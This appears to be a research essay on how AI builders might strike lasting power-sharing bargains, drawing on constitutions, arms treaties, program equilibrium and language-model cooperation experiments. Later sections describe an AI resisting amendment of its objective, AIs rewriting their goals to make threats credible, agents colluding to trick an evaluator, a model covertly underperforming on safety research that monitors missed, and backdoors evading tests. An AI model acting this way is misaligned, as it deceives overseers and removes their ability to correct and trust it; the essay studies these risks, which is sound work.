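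Constitutions tend to live longer if they are flexible, inclusive and specific. Flexible ones are easy to adjust. Inclusive ones are approved by an elected assembly or a referendum, and give much of the population a say afterwards. Specific ones go into detail. Details go out of date, but negotiators who argue over them discover their disagreements early and have more to lose if they must start again. The United States Constitution is an exception, since it has lasted despite being short, hard to amend and the work of a narrow group. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked for most of her life and lived to 122.

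A constitution that survives longer has more time to collect amendments, so counting amendments would make flexibility appear to help constitutions last even if it had no effect. Elkins and colleagues therefore used each constitution's written amendment procedure to estimate how easy it was to amend. They also controlled for the country's wealth, its political system and how long its previous constitutions had lasted. This reduces the risk of reverse causation, but politicians who already trust each other may both write easy amendment rules and keep their constitutions.

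Later tests give mixed support. Gabriel Negretto's "Replacing and Amending Constitutions" (2012) found that Latin American countries were more likely to replace a constitution when politicians couldn't adapt it by amendment or interpretation, and when it concentrated power. But Ginsburg and Melton found in 2015 that a country's habit of amending its previous constitution predicted amendments better than the formal rule did. AI builders who copied a flexible amendment rule might not get the habit of amending.

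In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton link a constitution's endurance to judicial review and a fairly low threshold for amendment. Norway's constitution dates from 1814. The news site The Local, citing their work, reports that only 14 of the roughly 900 constitutions in history have lasted 100 years. Many of the others are still too young to have done so. Norwegian politicians propose an amendment after one election and vote on it only after the next, so its sponsors can't be sure who will hold power by then.

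A constitution may also last because politicians have replaced its contents piece by piece. Its survival is not necessarily a success for a party that lost its guaranteed share through those changes.

### South Africa's temporary cabinet

South Africa's negotiators combined temporary terms with permanent ones. The African National Congress (ANC) expected to win any free election, and the National Party, which had governed under apartheid, wanted a lasting place in government. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, proposed a "sunset clause", under which the two parties would share power for a fixed number of years.

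South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 provided for a unity government until 1999. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly was entitled to a proportional share of the cabinet, and a party with at least 80 could choose a deputy president. In the April 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party 43. The National Party took six of the 27 ministries, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. Ministers had to seek consensus, but the majority could decide, so the National Party had no veto.

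An elected assembly would write the final constitution, subject to 34 principles that the negotiators had agreed on before the election. These included a bill of rights, independent courts, powers for the provinces and special majorities for amendments. The text needed the votes of two-thirds of the assembly, and the ANC was 15 votes short. A new Constitutional Court would then check the text against the principles.

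The National Party failed to get permanent power-sharing into the final text, which the assembly adopted on 8 May 1996. De Klerk announced the next day that the party would leave the government, and it had left by the end of June. In September, the Constitutional Court refused to approve the text, partly because it gave the provinces too little power and protected the bill of rights too weakly. The assembly rewrote those parts, and the court approved the new version in December.

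The court thus enforced the agreed principles after the National Party had given up its ministries. This is probably one reason the settlement survived the end of power-sharing. White South Africans still had property rights, courts and votes, and the National Party still governed the Western Cape province. The cabinet seats were a temporary guarantee of the kind that Johnson found ineffective, but the other protections would outlast the next election.

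A less flattering explanation is that the National Party had no alternative. President Nelson Mandela's government had taken control of the army two years earlier. Inkatha, whose supporters had recently been fighting the ANC's, stayed in the cabinet, so the party that left was not the one most likely to return to violence. The ANC could also win elections without cheating. South Africa is therefore a good precedent for replacing a seat with legal protection, but a weaker one for doing so while both sides can still fight. A junior AI builder could accept losing its place on a joint board if its share of the objective were secure without it, but Washington and Beijing have no shared court that could send an agreement back for revision, as South Africa's Constitutional Court did with the draft constitution.

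### New START runs out

The United States and Russia let their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, expire with nothing to replace it. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The limits were to last ten years, and the parties could extend them by no more than five. They agreed on the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

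In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but the American government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). A month before the treaty was due to expire, Trump told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026).

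The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The press reported talks about an informal six-month understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, said, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) reports that there were still no negotiations on a successor in July.

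On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise takes up one sentence of their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and they announced no steps towards new limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) calls it encouraging that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

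The end date was only one reason New START lapsed. American officials disliked the treaty because it excluded China and did not limit Russia's shorter-range weapons, and they might have abandoned a permanent treaty for the same reasons. The United States had already left the missile defence and intermediate-range treaties, neither of which had an end date. But to leave New START early, a government would have had to give three months' notice and state which extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, whereas it could let the treaty expire without explanation.

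It is too early to say whether New START's expiry has caused an arms race. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly get ahead by adding warheads to its missiles if the United States began to expand its arsenal. An American official pointed out that the United States also had spare weapons to deploy. Both sides so have a reason to move early, and without inspections each would have trouble proving that it had not done so. Expiry can also be harmless. START I expired in December 2009 and New START did not take effect until February 2011, but negotiators were already working on the replacement when START I ended.

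### Antarctica's quiet review

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military activity and sets aside the territorial claims that seven of them had made. After thirty years, any country with voting rights could call a conference to review the treaty, according to the English text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). If nobody called one, or the conference failed, the treaty would continue. A country that wanted changes and couldn't get them ratified could eventually leave, but it couldn't end the treaty for the others.

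Some people expected trouble in 1991. The foreword to Klotz's book on American policy in Antarctica raised the possibility of "major revision in 1991 and possibly even elimination". Countries prepared for a negotiation. The number with voting rights roughly doubled in the 1980s, partly because governments wanted a say over the continent's minerals. To qualify, they had to carry out substantial research there, so their competition for influence mostly produced research stations.

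The date passed and no country asked for a conference. By then the members had tackled the hardest question, mining, separately. They agreed on rules for it in 1988, but the rules needed the support of every country with a territorial claim, and by 1989 it was clear that they wouldn't get it, according to a note on the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988). In 1991 the members instead signed a protocol that bans mining. Countries can call a review of the protocol from 2048, but the ban continues unless they agree on something to replace it. Many people wrongly think that it expires in 2048.

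Antarctica was an easy case, since nobody was making money from its minerals. The main thing for AI builders to copy is that the terms continued by default. A country that had become stronger than the others by 1991 could ask for better terms, but it couldn't get them by waiting for the old ones to expire.

### A ten-year deal between builders

Forethought's 2026 paper considers dividing an AI bargain into stages. The United States and China might first agree only on resources likely to be useful within twenty years, and promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if the first bargain were unwise, as it might be if each government were unsure how its values will change or whether to trust its AI advice. Forethought suggests that the Antarctic Treaty may have been possible only because its signatories, who didn't know what the continent was worth,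 could revisit the agreement later.

The difficulty is that one side may be stronger by then. Suppose, as in Forethought's earlier example, that the two countries have even odds of winning a race for 10,000 units and their utility is logarithmic. A permanent deal gives each 5,000. Under a ten-year deal, they divide everything again in year ten, by Nash's rule and according to their odds at that time:

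| Leader's chance of winning a race in year ten | Leader gets | Other gets | What this prospect is worth to each today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 8,850 | 1,150 | 3,200 |
| 99% | 9,850 | 150 | 1,200 |

The last column shows the guaranteed amount each country would accept today in place of an equal chance of ending up ahead or behind. With logarithmic utility, this is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. If one country is sure to reach 90 per cent but nobody knows which, the short deal is worth over a third less than the permanent one. It is still far better than racing now, which is worth 100.

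But the table leaves out what the countries do during the ten years. In the 90 per cent case, the leader gets 7,700 units more than its rival, so each has a strong reason to spend that time trying to get ahead. If both do, their odds may end up unchanged, and they will have spent a decade in the danger they signed the deal to avoid. Forethought warns that the original deal might then break down before its end date.

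A random date would leave no obvious final year to prepare for, but each country would still benefit from being ahead when the date came. Antarctica's default would help more, because equal shares would continue until both countries agreed to change them. The country that was ahead could then improve its position only by breaking the deal, and its rival could treat that like any other breach.

### Binding the future early

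The case for making a permanent deal now is that part of the gain exists only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought compares the deal to insurance, which a homeowner can't buy after lightning has struck the house. Countries that don't know which position they will occupy also have a reason to make every position tolerable. They resemble the people in a thought experiment, made famous by Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who choose a society's rules before they know their place in it. The result might be fairer as well as safer. A future with two centres of power also leaves more room for comparison and trade than one with a single ruler.

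The case against settling early is that people may give away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. A government that signs away half the future before thinking about what it wants to do with it could make a similar mistake.

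Forethought suggests safeguards, mostly for private deals. The parties could agree to let a future AI model cancel a deal that was a serious mistake given what they could have known at the time. In a settlement between great powers, the losing side would probably call every disappointment a mistake, and might use this clause to reopen the whole bargain.

A cap on how much people can commit looks more useful. Suppose the United States and China guarantee each other only 1,000 units and leave the other 8,000 to whichever of them wins. The winner ends up with 9,000 and the loser with 1,000, a prospect worth 3,000 to each today. Measured in utility, the small guarantee achieves 87 per cent of what an equal split would, and it leaves four-fifths of the future uncommitted. But the countries would still have a lot to race for, and the winner would have to honour the guarantee. A party with linear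 utility would gain nothing from the guarantee unless it also made the race less dangerous.

### Amending an AI's objective

A very powerful AI might resist a change that both countries wanted. An AI that gives them equal weight divides the 10,000 units equally and scores 3.699 on its objective. Changing the weights to 70-30 would give one country 7,000 units and the other 3,000, which scores only 3.661 on the old objective. An AI that pursues only the old objective therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Today's systems don't have such tidy objectives, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

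The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting an AI's score to make it indifferent to amendments. In this example, the AI would get a bonus of 0.038 if the countries changed the weights, so it would score the same either way. But it would also lose nothing if the amendment procedure stopped working, so it would have no reason to maintain the procedure.

The parties may block changes too. If the objective is efficient, any new weights help one country at the other's expense, so a rule that requires both to agree will stop nearly every change to their shares, though they can still correct an error that hurts both. A rule that let one country act alone would be much worse, since that country could give itself everything.

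Builders writing an amendment rule would have to settle at least these points:

| What they must specify | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Who has to agree, and who inherits a party's vote | A coup or a company takeover hands the vote to somebody the others never accepted |
| Which parts they can change | One builder alters how the AI measures the other's utility and leaves the weights alone |
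| How the AI recognises free consent | Threats, or persuasion by the AI itself, produce the necessary votes |
| How long they wait between proposal and vote | A builder with a brief advantage forces a change through |
| What the AI does in the meantime | It completes the disputed action before anyone can vote |
| How they can change the rule itself | One amendment removes all the other protections |

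Norway's delay would guard against a party exploiting a temporary advantage, but a faulty objective could do a lot of damage before the vote. The builders could let either party pause a disputed activity immediately and require both to agree before the objective changed. A pause can't recover resources the AI has already used, so the builders might also tell it to leave most distant resources untouched for the first few decades.

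## Whether AI systems could keep bargains that people break

Power-sharing settlements need amendment rules, vetoes and inspections partly because people can hide their intentions and later change their minds. In 1943 nobody could check whether Lebanon's leaders meant to hold the census that would have settled the ratio of seats. If AI systems could show each other their intentions and bind themselves to them, human precedents might be a poor guide to bargains between them.

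### Why machines might find it easier

Dai, who suggested in 2008 that AIs could merge by building a successor together, argued in 2019 that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than people do. Two AIs might read each other's code, change their goals in ways the other could check, or hand everything to a joint successor. Dai thinks the main obstacle to human cooperation is enforcing deals. The staff of a large company would all gain if everybody stopped shirking and playing office politics, but no contract can make them stop. Dai also expects designers to explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did. Some of these minds would cooperate much better than people do, which would give them an advantage over their competitors.

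Human control could make it harder for AI systems to keep bargains with each other. An AI that lets its owner switch it off or rewrite its goals can't promise much to another AI, because the owner could cancel the promise. An amendment rule that makes a compromise objective safer for its builders might also make the AI a less reliable partner to other AIs.

An AI normally has a reason to keep its goals as they are, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception. Suppose an AI needs Alice's help, which is worth 10 to it and costs her 3, and promises her 5 in return. Once she has helped, the AI would gain 5 by not paying, so Alice expects it to break its promise and refuses. But if the AI first changes its goals so that breaking the promise counts as a loss of 6, it will pay, so Alice helps.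 By its original goals, the AI ends up 5 better off than if she had refused.

Changing its own goals to make a promise believable works only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of what it wants. The AI would also have to do this before it gained a decisive strategic advantage, because afterward it would have no reason to bind itself. An AI could make threats believable in the same way, by giving itself a desire for revenge. The change also might not last. In a short story that Miller and colleagues include, an AI that has adopted kinder goals worries that its earlier self hid a mechanism to switch them back and then falsified its memories. If the AI itself can't rule this out, a rival's inspectors would find it even harder to do so.

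### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a simple version of this idea, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. Suppose two builders can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Without programs, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

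Now suppose both builders submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two programs are identical, so they cooperate and each builder gets 2. If one builder secretly submits a program that always defects, the code no longer matches, so CliqueBot defects too and the cheat gets 0 instead of 2. Neither builder gains by switching to another program. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced CliqueBot in 2004, called this a program equilibrium.

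CliqueBot is fragile, because it would defect against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. A later program, DupocBot, cooperates if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they search far enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs will cooperate. Their code shows that if this statement has a short enough proof, both will find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

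The advantage disappears if a player can change its program without the other noticing. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if both players can always do this, the stable outcomes are the same as in the game without programs. They also simulated eight programs that received only partial information about each other. In one set of simulations, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure that they faced a suitable partner. They all defected when the information removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty about the other program, but at 48 per cent every simulated population came to cooperate fully.

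Those percentages depend on the eight programs and shouldn't be applied to real inspections. But the sharp jump suggests that partial inspection might help builders very little until it passes some threshold, and that more cautious builders would need more of it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify each other exactly. Even then, readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

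### Hidden goals, copies and fairness

Nobody can read today's AI models in this way. Whatever goals a model has are spread across billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. One sceptic has compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai replies that AIs needn't write their goals down as a formula and might only have to find the part of each network that contains the goals and combine the two parts. If a network's goals are too entangled for that, Dai expects competitors with more separable goals to replace it. Even if that happens, builders may have to make their bargain first.

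An AI would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code it was running. If it could rewrite its goals at will, a long record of honesty would be less reassuring than the same record in a person. Miller and colleagues accept that this ability weakens the trust that normally comes from reputation.

AI systems may also be harder to punish than people. People have bodies, which makes it difficult to hide from the police, while an AI could leave copies of itself elsewhere before it broke a deal. Inspections that track chips would help, because a copy needs chips to run, but they might miss a copy stored as a file, which needs almost none.

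Dai used a hypothetical war to explain why enforcement matters even when both sides agree about their chances. Suppose A would beat B nine times in ten, and fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, with A winning on nine faces, and save that cost. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway and will probably win. B's chance of defeat rises from 90 per cent to 99 (90 plus nine-tenths of the remaining 10), so B has no reason to accept the roll.

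AIs that could bind themselves to respect a die roll would solve that problem, but they would still have to agree on the odds. If the winner gets something worth $10 trillion, A is better off rolling than fighting when its chance of winning the roll is above 80 per cent, and B is better off rolling when it has any chance at all. A might insist on a 97 per cent chance because it is stronger, while B offers A no more than 85 per cent because A is saving the cost of a war. If both had bound themselves to reject anything worse, they would fight, even though each could have trusted the other to respect the roll.

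In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges argues that even two superintelligent negotiators could fail to reach a bargain because they had learned different ideas of an acceptable offer. People differ in a similar way in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the average offer among Western students was usually 42 to 48 per cent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. AI systems trained separately might differ at least as much.

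### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which each player gains by defecting but everybody does better if all cooperate. They told each model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise its own points. They then added arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile and measured how much of the possible gain the models achieved, from zero if everybody defected to 100 per cent if everybody cooperated. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the more successful models.

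| Arrangement | Gain achieved by all six models | Gain after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Playing the same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, but seeing their past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator that acts for players who choose to delegate | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what players do | 80% | 100% |

The models wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. For example, in a game where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing, a contract could require every defector to give the other player 2. A lone defector would then end up with 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The models were often good at finding such terms, and a group often needed only one well-designed proposal.

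But the experimenters' software made the payments automatically, so no model could sign a contract and then break it. The high score for contracts is evidence that models can find a good deal, but not that they would keep one. Repeated play is closer to a bargain without a court, because only the prospect of retaliation forced the models to cooperate. However, each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and no player could become strong enough to ignore the others. A builder with a decisive lead would be able to ignore its rivals, and would not face a likely next round in which they could retaliate.

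Other experiments let models read each other's strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated cooperation game and asked whether each program would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time even after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, though the programs were complete and fairly short. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. The models wouldn't need a formal proof of how a partner would behave, but the assurance would only be as reliable as their judgement.

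Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other, revising them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. They told some copies to avoid deception, some to deceive when it paid, and others only to maximise their score. They then simulated which type would spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive one could take over, but in a more complicated game about collecting coins, the pure score-maximisers drove out both. Honest programs therefore did not always win, even though opponents could read each other's previous code.

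Models also differ a lot from people and from each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models. People cooperate in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions, but every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. Only one made offers in the ultimatum game close to the human average of 40 per cent. A builder's choice of model might affect a negotiation as much as the model's instructions.

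AI agents may also cooperate against the people they work for. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency largely to prevent this, since some safety methods rely on one AI reporting another's misbehaviour. They cite reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. So AIs that reliably keep a bargain with each other might still break the one their builders made.

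None of these experiments can show whether a much stronger system would keep a promise it could safely break. The models played for points, and most of them were already well behind the best available by the end of 2026. A stronger system might cooperate in a small game because the game looked like a test, then behave differently when its choices had real consequences.

### Could anyone check a model's objective today?

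Suppose two builders have jointly trained a model to give their interests equal weight, and one of them wants to check that it does. That builder could test the model in many situations, but the tests would show only how it behaves in those. If the model wrongly favoured the other builder in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a case. A backdoor would be even harder to find, because its author would try to keep any test from triggering it.

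The best public evidence on how well outsiders can check a model is about whether it is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a less demanding question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

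This is a discouraging result for builders, because a joint system would have to be very capable to be worth merging for. By then, builders could no longer take reassurance from the system's limited abilities and would have to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate. They would also need a much more precise answer, because a model could be safe for humanity and still favour one builder by 55 to 45.

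The October review is an imperfect test of what inspectors could achieve, because the reviewers had limited access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR drew on extensive private data for its second review, on the risks of automating AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Better access evidently allows reviewers to disagree on specific points. But Anthropic invited METR in, and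 it is hard to imagine Washington giving Chinese inspectors similar access to an American laboratory.

Developers miss problems even when they have full access to their own models. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that staff had noticed only while using a model internally, because earlier tests had not covered them. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, and that models may have just learned to do well on the published tests. If so, builders can't yet expect anyone to verify a clause stating that a model holds the agreed objective.

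### Who has to bargain first

People will therefore have to make the first bargain themselves, before they have AI negotiators they can trust. Torges argues that developers can't safely settle only the urgent points and leave the rest to more capable systems, because training may already have fixed what each system treats as a fair deal. Torges calls the result "incompatibility problems all the way down". Suppose two sides each have a system that accepts only a rule giving its own side 60 per cent. Any method of choosing between the two rules would favour one side, so the systems would have to bargain over the method too.

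The developers might find it easier to agree because neither yet knows which rule will favour it, as with an early deal on shares. People also tend to care more about avoiding disaster than about getting the largest possible share, which should help. A more far-sighted AI, however, would see exactly what it stood to lose under each rule.

Torges doesn't think agreement between developers is guaranteed. In a close race, both may commit to incompatible plans before either knows what the other has chosen. If one is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice, but the leader may by then be close to a decisive strategic advantage. Not knowing which rule they prefer also helps developers agree, but a developer that has privately tested both rules on its own models may already know which one it wants.

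Developers who can't agree on a joint system could still make their separate systems compatible. Systems usually bargain best with partners like the ones they met in training, so the developers could train their systems against each other or agree on some of the rewards. Both developers would still have the means to fight, but an accidental breakdown between their systems would be less likely. This would also require much less trust than building a joint system.

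AI advisers could help with the first bargain when people can check their work. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of formal proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results, and nobody has to trust them, because a separate program checks every step. Advisers could similarly look for loopholes in a draft treaty, since a lawyer can confirm a loophole once they point it out. They could also propose terms neither side had considered, as the models did with their contracts.

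Using an AI to certify a rival's model is riskier because nobody has a simple way to check its verdict. If B's AI classifies A's model as honest, B has to trust that its own AI is competent and that the two systems aren't colluding. The builders could test a verifier by planting flaws in sample models and counting how many it finds. Finding 19 out of 20 would justify some confidence, but the builders worry most about flaws they wouldn't think to plant.

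The builders could agree now to limit and count their chips, and merge only after a verifier had passed such a test. But one builder might pull ahead while they waited, and until the verifier was ready they would have only human inspectors and ordinary threats to enforce the deal.
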